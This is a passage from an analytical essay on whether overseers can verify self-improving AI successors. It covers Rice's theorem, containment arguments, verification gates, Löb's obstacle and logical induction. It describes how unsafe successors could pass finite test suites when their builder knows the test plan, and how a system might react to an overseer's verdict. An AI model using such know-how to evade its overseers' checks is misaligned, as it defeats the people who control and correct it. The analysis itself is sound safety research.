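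Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after proofs that change every entry along the diagonal of a table. An onlooker can still predict the light correctly every time by working out what the machine will announce, as long as they don't tell the machine.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, extended such limits from prediction to observation and memory. He describes an "inference device" by two functions on the set *U* of all possible histories of the universe. For a history *u*, *X*(*u*) is the device's setup and *Y*(*u*) is its yes-or-no answer. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every value *γ* that Γ can take, there is a setup *x* such that, in every history with *X*(*u*) = *x*, the answer is yes exactly when Γ(*u*) = *γ*. This definition is broad because it includes devices whose answers are right by accident.

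Even so, every device fails to infer something. Let Γ be the device's own answer, and ask whether that answer will be no. To be correct, the device would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no, which is impossible. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, considers a remedy that resembles AI oversight. A second device is added to handle the question the first cannot answer correctly, then a third, and an "overseer" chooses among them. But the whole collection, including the overseer, is also an inference device, so there is a question it cannot answer correctly either.

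In a second theorem, Wolpert proves that no two devices can infer each other if each can be set up in any way regardless of the other's setup. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice will answer yes, while Alice has to say whether Bob will answer no. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them is wrong. So even if two inspectors can read each other's code in full, they can't both be sure of predicting each other's verdicts.

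These theorems hold even in a finite, deterministic universe and for machines more powerful than any computer. They give the existence claim exact support, provided that an overseer's task includes every question about the world that contains it, which is a big condition. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) argues that Popper's and Wolpert's models suit the predictability of the physical world as a whole better than that of particular processes. Whether a successor will leak passwords is a question about a particular process, and the answer needn't depend on the overseer's verdict. It could if the successor saw the verdict and reacted to it, which is a good reason to keep verdicts from the successor.

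Thomas Breuer's *The impossibility of accurate self-measurements* (1995) proves that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a larger system that includes the observer. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* describes the theorem as valid for both classical and quantum measurements.

For example, suppose a system has ten on-off switches, and three of them make up the observer's memory. The whole system has 1,024 possible states, but the observer has only eight, each compatible with 128 states of the whole. The observer can't tell those 128 apart, however good its instruments are. This limit doesn't apply to a self-printing program because it reproduces one fixed text, whereas Breuer's observer would need a different record for every state the system might be in.

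The observer can still answer coarser questions. A single switch is enough to record whether any of the seven outside its memory is on.

### How complex an overseer has to be

Ellen doubts that a control system simpler than the AI it controls could track which outputs are lethal. People often support such doubts with two results from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback.

W. Ross Ashby stated the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A regulator responds to a disturbance, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. Suppose there are *d* possible disturbances and *r* possible responses, and that different disturbances given the same response always produce different outcomes. Then at least *d*/*r* different outcomes can occur, whatever rule the regulator follows, because it must give the same response to at least *d*/*r* of the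 disturbances. With 1,000 disturbances and ten responses, at least 100 outcomes are possible. The regulator would need 1,000 responses to hold the outcome at a single value.

Fewer responses are needed when different disturbances can lead to the same outcome. If up to *k* of them can do this under one response, the minimum number of responses falls to *d*/(*rk*). A thermostat can handle thousands of kinds of weather by turning a heater on or off, because it only has to keep the room within a range, such as 18 to 22 degrees. Likewise, an overseer that decides whether to release a successor may need only two responses, release and withhold. If withholding is safe whatever fault the successor has, it deals with every fault. The law doesn't cover how hard it is to choose the right response.

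Roger Conant and Ashby proved the good regulator theorem in a 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their setting, each state of the system has a fixed probability. The regulator chooses an action, which may depend on the state and may be random, and the state and action determine the outcome. An optimal regulator minimizes the outcome's entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Conant and Ashby showed that the simplest optimal regulators always take the same action in the same state, so their behavior is a function *h* from states to actions.

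The regulator has to be a "model" only in this sense. The function may assign the same action to many different states, as when a thermostat turns on the heater in every kind of cold weather. If one action produces the same outcome in every state, a regulator that always takes it is optimal, even though it contains no information about the system. Low entropy doesn't guarantee safety either, since a regulator that produced the same harmful outcome every time would also be optimal.

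So neither result shows that an overseer must be as complex as what it oversees when it only has to keep a coarse outcome within range. It might still need to be very complex if small differences between successors decided which ones were dangerous. Ellen asks how thoroughly lethal and harmless outputs are mixed together among all the outputs an AI could produce, but does not measure this. If they are closely mixed, a coarse test will keep misclassifying them.

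### Checking a compiler from outside

A compiler translates human-readable source code into binary code that a processor can run. Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they need an earlier version to build the next one. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson pointed out that reading a program's source code isn't enough to show that the program is trustworthy unless you also trust the tools that built and run it.

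David A. Wheeler developed a check called diverse double-compiling, which he set out in full in a 2009 dissertation. Suppose engineers have a compiler *A* in binary form, the source code *S* from which its makers claim to have built it, and an unrelated compiler *T*. In the simplest case, where *A* reproduces itself exactly when it compiles *S*, they proceed as follows:

1. They compile *S* with *T*. The resulting binary will look different from *A*, because *T* translates in its own way, but it should behave as *S* prescribes.
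2. They use this new binary to compile *S* again.
3. They compare the second result with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* is what its makers claim, then *A* and the binary from step 1 are two translations of the same source code. Both should translate *S* identically, so the result of step 2 should match *A* exactly. A match means that *A* corresponds to *S*, so people can learn what *A* does by examining *S*. A mismatch may be a sign of tampering, but it can also have an innocent cause, such as the makers using a slightly different version of the source. Wheeler applied the method to the widely used GNU C compiler, with Intel's compiler as *T*, and found a match.

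The conclusion depends on *T* translating *S* correctly and on the step 1 binary producing the same output from the same input every time, without adding the date, for example. The engineers also have to trust the computers they use and the program that compares the files. *T* can be slow, and it can have bugs or even malicious code, as long as these don't affect this test. To defeat the check, an attacker would have to sabotage both compilers in matching ways, and the engineers can make that harder by repeating the check with a third compiler.

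The method avoids the problem of self-inspection because *A* plays no part in judging itself. The engineers still have to trust something, but they can choose something the makers of *A* never touched. The check doesn't show that *S* is free of faults, so someone still has to read *S*.

Developers would find it hard to do the same for a trained network. The nearest equivalent of source code is the training program and its data, and a second laboratory could repeat the training with different software and hardware. But large training runs rarely produce bit-for-bit identical networks, because differences in the order of the arithmetic change how numbers round. A match would also be less useful, because reading the training data leaves most of a network's behaviour unknown, whereas a programmer can learn a good deal about what a compiler does from its source code.

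## What do the impossibility theorems about verifying self-improving AI prove?

An overseer that has a successor's complete code still has to work out what the code will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in general, even when the only question is whether another program will ever stop. Several recent papers build on his result to argue that nobody can verify a self-improving AI. The classical theorems they rely on are correct but rule out only a verifier held to a very demanding standard. Some of the papers' conclusions don't follow from their proofs.

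### Rice's theorem

Mathematicians call Turing's question the halting problem. His argument works like the box with the red and green lights. Suppose a test could always tell whether a given program stops. Someone could then write a program that applies the test to its own code, then runs forever if the test predicts that it will stop and stops if the test predicts that it won't. The test would be wrong about that program, so no such test exists. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, which means that no program can answer every case correctly in a finite time.

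Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about behaviour. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, counting "runs forever" as a possible result. "Never prints a password" is semantic, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because two programs of different lengths can behave identically. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

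The proof turns any checker for such a property into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print a password, and someone wants to know whether program *x* stops on input *w*. They proceed as follows:

1. They write a new program *N*. Whatever input it receives, *N* first runs *x* on *w*, throws away the result, and then prints a password.
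2. If *x* stops on *w*, then *N* goes on to print the password. If *x* runs forever, *N* never gets past its first stage and prints nothing.
3. They give the code of *N* to the checker without running it. The verdict "prints a password" means that *x* stops, and the verdict "never prints one" means that *x* runs forever.

No program can solve the halting problem, so the checker can't exist. The same proof works for any other non-trivial property if the second stage of *N* imitates a program that differs from one that runs forever in whether it has that property.

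The theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct verdict on every program. It does not rule out one that handles only some programs or sometimes answers "don't know".

### The dispute over containment

In 2017 Roman Yampolskiy introduced the word "unverifiability" for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software or the behaviour of intelligent agents. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he claimed that the problem of controlling advanced AI has no solution. He argued that people can at best make AI safer, never 100% safe, and that this isn't good enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

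Yampolskiy concentrated on the worst case, a recursively self-improving superintelligence, because a solution to it would also cover the easier cases. But if the worst case is unsolvable, the easier cases may still be solvable. Yampolskiy accepts this for simple programs, saying that one that plays noughts and crosses can be verified from its source code.

Other papers draw similarly broad conclusions. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from the results of Turing and Gödel that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* concludes that developers should give up on perfect control and manage the risk instead.

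*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known argument of this kind. It describes a program that runs an arbitrary machine *T* on an input *I* and then executes an instruction called HarmHumans. *T* has no connection to the outside world, so running it hurts nobody, and the program does harm if and only if *T* halts. A procedure that could tell whether any program will harm people would therefore solve the halting problem.

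This is a valid application of Rice's method to arbitrary programs. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate every other program and that its language includes the instruction HarmHumans. But a program that can simulate any other need not act on the results. If it writes them to a log file and never uses HarmHumans, it is safe, and a programmer can see this by reading the code. The undecidable cases arise only if someone builds the machine so that the outcome of an arbitrary program can trigger the harm.

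The definition of containment is also strict. A control strategy has to block the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it wouldn't, so keeping the machine switched off doesn't count as containment, even though it prevents all harm.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, points out that designers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers can also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a person with paper and pencil is in effect a universal machine. CSER replied that this doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to compute. It conceded that complex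 programs may still be unpredictable in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk.

In their 2016 paper, Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment to the busy beaver problem, which asks how many symbols a Turing machine of a given size can write before it stops. The general problem is undecidable, and at the time nobody knew whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. An undecidable problem can thus have many cases that people can solve. But one six-state machine mentioned in the paper runs for more than 10^36,534 steps, so particular cases can quickly become very hard.

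CSER's reply works best for a finished program that designers have time to study. Self-improvement makes the overseer's job more general, because the overseer must handle successors that nobody has written yet. But it doesn't have to handle every possible program, since it can refuse any successor that doesn't come in a form it can check. Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions, arguing that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change will need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. No theorem supports this claim about what useful AI requires. A general language doesn't by itself rule out verification either, since CSER notes that engineers have proved that an operating system was implemented correctly.

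### Machines built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They propose building AI only from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. They also want every system to be guaranteed to halt.

An ordinary neural network meets the second condition because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If its inputs are *L* bits long, a verifier could in principle run it on all 2^*L* of them and pass each input and output to a "judge", a program that decides whether the output is acceptable. This is hopeless in practice, because even a 100-character prompt, at eight bits per character, has about 10^241 possible values.

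Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless substitute that the judge accepts. Every output then passes the judge, whatever the network produces, but the system needs extra computation and some of its answers are useless. They say the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge.

The scheme is harder to apply to agents, because an outer loop can keep calling a language model forever even if the model finishes every answer, and a judge that checks single answers doesn't check what the whole loop does. Melo and colleagues propose either a counter that forces the loop to end or an objective in which the penalty for running eventually exceeds any reward. The counter guarantees that the system stops, but the objective does so only if the system actually pursues it, which is part of what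 the verifier is supposed to determine.

The paper's title also overstates what halting achieves. Consider a program that accepts any whole number *n*, runs a machine *x* for *n* steps, and prints a password if *x* stops within them. The program halts on every input, but it is safe from ever printing the password exactly when *x* never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every *x*. Checking every case requires a limit on the inputs as well as on the running time. Melo and colleagues, whose networks have both limits, acknowledge that even then halting makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned.

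### Does safety survive a rewrite?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), an unreviewed preprint from June, extends these arguments to systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita first responds to Melo and colleagues. He grants that a verifier can check any one finite system by exhaustive search. But by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, no algorithm can certify such properties across all finite systems, and self-modification might produce any of them next.

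An overseer doesn't have to certify every future version in advance if it can check each new one before running it. But checking can still take an impractical amount of computation. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has a finite number of positions, roughly 10^44, but far too many to search.

In his main argument, he numbers all programs and represents self-modification as a rewriting operator Φ, a computable rule that turns any program's number into its successor's number. Starting from version *x*₀, the rule gives *x*₁ = Φ(*x*₀), then *x*₂ = Φ(*x*₁), and so on. He requires that programs with the same behaviour have successors with the same behaviour.

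Let *P* be the property of being safe. Theorem 7 assumes that a program which never answers anything counts as unsafe, that its successor under Φ is also unsafe, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. According to the theorem, no algorithm can then decide for every program whether it has the same safety status as its successor. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of having the same status as one's successor. This property is semantic, and the assumptions ensure that some programs have it and others don't.

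Gumbau Mezquita then states, as Corollary 4, that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and decide whether its successor will be safe. He calls this an immediate consequence, but his own example shows that it isn't. In that example, "safe" means total (giving an answer for every input), and Φ produces a successor that answers at most the input 0. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so an overseer that knows the current program is safe can always correctly answer "the successor is unsafe". Theorem 7 still holds in this example, but only because no algorithm can tell whether the *current* program is total, and the corollary assumes that the overseer already knows that it is.

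A different example, which is not in the preprint, repairs this part of the corollary. Call a program safe if it never prints a certain forbidden value, and let Φ replace every 0 that a program prints with that value. For each machine *x*, consider this program:

1. It runs *x* on the code of *x*.
2. If that run ends, it prints 0.

The program is safe for every *x*, because it prints either 0 or nothing. Its successor prints the forbidden value if and only if the run of *x* ends. An algorithm that could decide for every *x* whether the successor is safe would solve the halting problem for machines that run on their own code, which is also undecidable. So even when the present version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide in general whether the next one will be. Unlike Theorem 7, this example counts printing nothing as safe, so it is a separate proof and not a special case.

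The second half of Corollary 4 is false. According to it, an overseer can certify lasting safety only if the system's behaviour eventually stops changing, and Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that only narrow AI can be certified safe forever. As a counterexample, let a program be safe if it answers every input and never answers −1, and let Φ add 1 to every answer. This meets all the conditions of Theorem 7. A program that never answers is unsafe, and so is its successor, while a program that always answers −2 is safe but has an unsafe successor. If the first program always answers 0, its successors always answer 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. The behaviour changes at every step, but one line of arithmetic proves that every version is safe.

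Φ is computable by definition, so an overseer can work out its successor's code and study it without running it, before deciding whether to allow the change. Gumbau Mezquita also says that the overseer can't recompute its certificate that early, but he recognises elsewhere that a system which waits for the verdict has no uncertified period. Waiting takes time, and in the repaired example the overseer may never reach a verdict.

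### Supervisors and test suites

Gumbau Mezquita argues that developers cannot get around these limits by having a second AI supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches will miss some violations. One strong enough to detect them must itself be a general AI, so nobody can certify that it will keep supervising correctly as it modifies itself, and adding another supervisor above it leaves the new one uncertified.

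The theorem assumes that every supervisor modifies itself. Developers could instead keep one fixed, like the stored judge in *AGI and Lock-in*, so that it couldn't change for the worse. The claim that a useful supervisor must be as powerful as what it supervises is also doubtful. A short program can check a proof about a very complicated program, because it only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule.

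Gumbau Mezquita's last theorem concerns verifiers that test a program on a finite set of inputs and approve it if it behaves correctly on all of them. For every such verifier, he constructs a sequence of unsafe programs that the verifier approves at every stage. Suppose the verifier tests version *t* on the inputs 0 to *t*, and version *t* answers only those inputs correctly. Version 10 passes all 11 tests and fails on every other input. Version 11 also answers input 11 correctly, so it passes the larger test but still fails on everything outside it.

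The construction works only if the program's builder knows the test plan in advance. If the overseer chooses inputs at random after the builder has finished, it will usually catch a fault that affects many of them. If one input in 1,000 triggers the fault, 5,000 random tests will miss it less than 1% of the time, but if only one in a trillion does, they will almost certainly miss it. Gumbau Mezquita doesn't claim that such sequences are likely to arise by accident, and he says it is an empirical question whether any real system will follow one.

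The theorem also covers only verifiers that never read the code. He argues that every verifier must be of this kind, because none can check infinitely many inputs. But someone who reads a program whose only instruction is "print 0" knows what it does on every input. The theorem is more relevant to trained networks, which developers have to judge largely by tests.

### A gate that judges improvements

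Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, explicitly distinguish soundness from completeness. They model a system that proposes updates to itself and an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each one. A true score, which may be impossible to compute, determines whether an update is an improvement. The gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

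The theorems prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. In the simplest version, a program scores 1 if it stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the present program *p* scores 0. The proof constructs a candidate *q* that runs the gate on the pair (*p*, *q*), then prints 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem lets *q* use its own code in this way. If the gate accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0 and is no improvement. If the gate rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

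A more capable gate has the same problem, because someone can build a new candidate from the new gate's code. But a gate that rejects *q* misses an improvement without letting anything bad through, so its designers can choose whether to risk rejecting good candidates or accepting bad ones.

Moser and colleagues consider several ways around the theorems. A gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time still fails, because an ordinary program could simulate all its possible choices and take the majority verdict. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the candidate it misjudges harder to find, but that candidate still exists. It also doesn't help to replace the gate with a search that only has to return some improvement whenever the proposals contain one. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a fixed computable procedure. But the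 person might not do better, and a candidate that could predict the person's verdict could use the same trick.

Both guarantees hold again if the gate gives each candidate *T* steps to run, considers at most *B* candidates, and limits the time for generating each one. It can then simulate them all and pick one that raises the score achieved within *T* steps, if there is one. The troublesome candidate is no longer a counterexample, because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. That takes more than *T* steps, so it scores 0.

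These guarantees apply only to the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise this score while lowering the true one. Suppose a system solves all ten of its tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so its limited score is 0. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After five updates, the limited score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can solve at all has fallen from ten to five. The gate made no mistakes as judged by the limited score, and the example involves neither self-reference nor an adversary. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally. It is still an open question how quickly such losses can build up when the system adapts to the test schedule.

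Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, applies Rice's theorem to general intelligence instead of safety. He defines general intelligence relative to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance and a resource budget. He then argues that no procedure, including one the system runs on itself, can certify generality both soundly and completely. He concludes that recursive self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on the system certifying its successor's generality. However, a system can improve without a certificate, or use one from a procedure that is sound but incomplete. The resource budget also weakens the proof, because Rice's theorem concerns all programs, not just those that stay within fixed limits. With finitely many tasks and a time limit on each, a verifier could decide whether a system is general by simulating it, much as in Moser and colleagues' result.

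### What a sound verifier gives up

Rice's theorem and the theorems built on it rule out verifiers that are both sound and complete. A verifier that is only sound can accept successors that come with a valid proof of safety and reject all others. In the repaired example, it would approve the successor for machines *x* that someone can prove never stop. For the others, it would keep the present version, which is safe. The developer then misses some improvements because of undecidability, but no unsafe successor gets through.

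Moser and colleagues cite the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, as the standard design of this kind. It rewrites its own code only after finding a proof that the change will increase its expected utility. The verifier doesn't have to find the proof, because whoever builds the successor can supply it as a certificate or convince the verifier through an exchange of questions and answers called an interactive proof.

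Every sound proof system lacks safety proofs for some safe programs. If a sound system could prove the safety of every program that never prints the forbidden value, one could decide whether any given program is safe by running it while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually, either the program would print the forbidden value or the search would find a proof of safety. But Rice's theorem shows that this question is undecidable, so no such system can exist.

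In this setting, the existence claim is true but fairly harmless. The verifier can't tell safe programs without proofs from unsafe ones, but it rejects both. A more capable overseer can find longer proofs or use stronger axioms, and so reject fewer safe programs by mistake, but it will always reject some. The size claim would require unsafe successors that the overseer keeps accepting, and undecidability doesn't imply that these exist.

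The loss may still be large. Developers have nothing close to a proof that a large trained network will behave well in open-ended use, so a strict gate would reject nearly every successor that AI companies now train. A company under competitive pressure is likely to accept successors based on tests instead. Gumbau Mezquita describes current practice roughly as certifying a system with, say, 99.9% confidence, letting it change once, and testing it again. This gives up soundness, and small error rates may add up over many modifications. The danger here comes from accepting successors without proof, a choice that the theorems help explain but don't make necessary.

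Even a sound verifier guarantees only the property that someone wrote down. The papers on containment avoid this difficulty by treating harm as a single instruction, or by assuming a judge that already captures human values. Real harm usually depends on how people and other systems respond to an output, so a proof of safety needs a model of the world and is only as good as that model. Suppose engineers prove that a medical pump never delivers more than 5 millilitres an hour, but the safe limit for the patient is 3. The proof is valid, but the pump could still deliver a dangerous dose. This can happen even if the pump has only ten settings and the engineers can check them all, so undecidability isn't the cause. A more powerful verifier given the same limit of 5 would also approve the pump.

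## Can a system justify trust in a successor that reasons better than it does?

A system that accepts only successors with a valid proof of safety will not accept an unsafe one. But in recursive self-improvement, each successor approves the next version, so the first system has to decide in advance whether those later approvals will be right. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, found that a system relying on proofs has trouble deciding this even when the successor is a copy of itself.

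### Judging choices that the overseer can't predict

A system cannot check a smarter successor by working out what the successor would do in every situation. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* explains that if the original system could predict every choice, the successor would not be smarter. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle in 2013, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds better than their own. Vingean reflection is reasoning about such a mind in general terms, without predicting its particular choices.

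People already trust chess computers that play better than they do. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. Its makers didn't know which moves it would play, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they could be confident that it was trying to win. Similarly, without knowing which actions its successor will take, a system can reason that the successor will act only after finding a proof that the action is safe.

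MIRI's researchers studied this problem with formal proofs because logic has exact rules for them. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

Let *T* be a consistent formal theory, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. The usual example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. *T* ⊢ *φ* means *T* proves the statement *φ*. Proofs are strings of symbols that numbers can encode, so *T* can express the statement "*T* proves *φ*", written □*φ*.

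Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that such a theory can't prove its own consistency. In symbols, *T* does not prove ¬□⊥, where ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, is more general:

If *T* ⊢ □*φ* → *φ*, then *T* ⊢ *φ*.

So the proof system *T* can prove "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true" only when it can already prove *φ*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a proof system being unable to trust itself except on statements it can already prove.

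The proof uses a sentence *ψ* that amounts to "if *T* proves this sentence, then *φ*". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists.

1. If *T* proves *ψ*, it can also prove that it does so, and the two together give *φ*. *T* can carry out this reasoning about itself, so *T* ⊢ □*ψ* → □*φ*.
2. Assume that *T* ⊢ □*φ* → *φ*. Combined with step 1, this gives *T* ⊢ □*ψ* → *φ*.
3. That is exactly what *ψ* states, so *T* ⊢ *ψ*.
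4. *T* can therefore prove □*ψ*, and by step 2 it proves *φ*.

Gödel's theorem is the case where *φ* is a contradiction, ⊥. "If *T* proves a contradiction, then the contradiction is true" means that *T* is consistent, so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

The argument assumes very little about □, so the problem extends beyond mathematical proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences like *ψ*. Many models in game theory and computer science use these logics. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

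### Why an agent can't approve its own copy

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, proposes another action together with a proof in *T* that it is at least as good as the fallback. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. Anyone who believes what *T* proves can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, however unreliable the suggester is.

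Now the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor that works in the same way and uses the same *T*. Suppose the agent already knows that the successor's fallback is as good as its own. It still has to prove that the successor's other choices will be no worse. Let *φ*(*a*) mean that action *a* is at least as good as the successor's fallback. The agent would like to argue as follows:

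1. The successor's code shows that it will either take its fallback or take some action *a* for which *T* proves *φ*(*a*).
2. If it takes the fallback, it does exactly as well as the fallback.
3. If *T* proves *φ*(*a*), then *φ*(*a*) is true.
4. So the successor will do at least as well as its fallback, whatever it chooses.

The agent can't prove step 3. It doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs □*φ*(*a*) → *φ*(*a*) for every available action. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove that only if it proves *φ*(*a*) for every action outright. The fallback would then have to be the worst thing the successor could do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

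An agent that could predict its successor's choice would need a proof about only that action. The obstacle arises because the agent must instead reason in general terms, as the Vingean principle requires of anyone judging a smarter system.

The copy may be safe. If ZFC is sound, an agent that acts only on ZFC proofs is as reliable after copying itself as before, but it can't use this argument to approve the copy. Undecidability forces the same kind of mistake on sound verifiers, which have to reject some safe successors. The obstacle limits what a system can justify about itself, but it doesn't show that any particular successor has a hidden fault.

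A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency, so a broken overseer could produce the same proof as a working one. Landry and Ellen are therefore right to distrust self-certification.

### Giving each generation a weaker theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest way around the obstacle gives each generation a weaker theory than the last. Let *T*₀ be ZFC. *T*₁ has the axioms of *T*₀ and, for every statement *φ*, the extra axiom "if *T*₀ proves *φ*, then *φ*". *T*₂ adds the same kind of axiom about *T*₁, and so on. Mathematicians can prove all these theories consistent by assuming that a certain very large infinite set exists, which is also how they usually prove ZFC consistent.

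Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam and must never let the water rise above ten metres. Building a successor counts as one of its actions.

- Program A reasons in *T*₂. It considers program B, which makes a move only when *T*₁ proves the move safe. A has the axiom "if *T*₁ proves that a move is safe, it is safe", so it can approve B without knowing what B will do.
- B reasons in *T*₁ and can approve program C, which relies on *T*₀, in the same way.
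- C reasons in *T*₀ and considers program D, a copy of itself on a faster computer. It would need "if *T*₀ proves that a move is safe, it is safe", which *T*₀ can't prove in general. C can't approve D.

Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent that starts with *T*₇ can rewrite itself only seven times by this method. Starting with a higher-numbered theory allows more rewrites, but the limit is always fixed at the start. C could go slightly further by restricting D to a finite set of C's axioms, because ZFC can prove that any finite set of its axioms is consistent. But D's theory would again be weaker than C's, even though the process is supposed to produce better reasoners.

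### What happens when an agent trusts itself too much

Someone could instead add an axiom to *T* stating that whatever *T* itself proves is true. By Gödel's theorem the resulting theory is inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Soares give an example of the bad decisions it would justify. An agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later. It reasons that waiting is fine, because next time it will either press the button or have proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button.

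In the procrastination paradox, an agent keeps putting off pressing a button because it trusts that its future self will press it. An agent that reasons in ZFC avoids this mistake and presses the button, because it can't assume that its future proofs will be right. The same limit stops it from approving a copy of itself, and any solution to that problem still has to prevent procrastination.

A more promising approach uses an endless series of true theories. Each can prove that the next one up is correct, but only about claims that something holds at every time *t*, where a computer can check any given *t*. "Up to time *t*, the AI has not destroyed the world" has this form, and the agent can approve any number of rewrites on that basis. "The button will get pressed eventually" does not, because no check at a single time could prove it false. Fallenstein and Soares show that "at least as good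 as the fallback" can also take this form if later rewards count for less and a computer can calculate them. The agent still has to start with a theory in the series, and its designers have to judge that the series is sound.

### Faster successors and logically stronger ones

A successor can reason better by finding proofs faster in the same theory or by using a theory with more axioms.

Suppose a faster successor takes an hour to find a proof in *T* that the original would have needed a thousand years to find. The proof has a million steps, and the original can check a thousand steps a second, so it finishes in about 17 minutes. It has then proved the claim for itself and doesn't need to trust the successor. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it restricts only what *T* can prove about claims it can't otherwise establish. The theorem is an obstacle to trusting all of the successor's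 proofs before anyone has seen them.

Checking works less well for a logically stronger successor. The original can confirm that each step of a proof follows from the successor's axioms, but it cannot confirm that the additional axioms are true. If C receives a proof in *T*₁ that a move is safe, it learns only that *T*₁ proves the move safe.

The original must stay in place and keep control to use finished proofs in this way. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act on them. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its own code. The system can then get much better at finding proofs, but the part that decides which proofs to act on stays the same. If every action needs a check, the original's speed limits how fast the whole system can act.

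### Trust based on probabilities

An agent might not need proof to trust its successor; 99% confidence could be enough. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) cites Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But escaping the theorem doesn't by itself give the agent a good reason for its confidence. A probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle still had the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

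Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a different method, logical induction, in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises them as it computes for longer. It requires that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited money by betting against these probabilities. This is weaker than the usual test of rational probabilities, which requires that no bookmaker can offer a set of bets that is certain to take the agent's money. The usual test is too strict for a reasoner with limited computing power, because a bookmaker who has computed more can always exploit it.

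A logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a claim at least 80% probability, it should already give the claim about 80% or more under that supposition. It can therefore defer to a version of itself that has thought longer, without knowing what that version will conclude.

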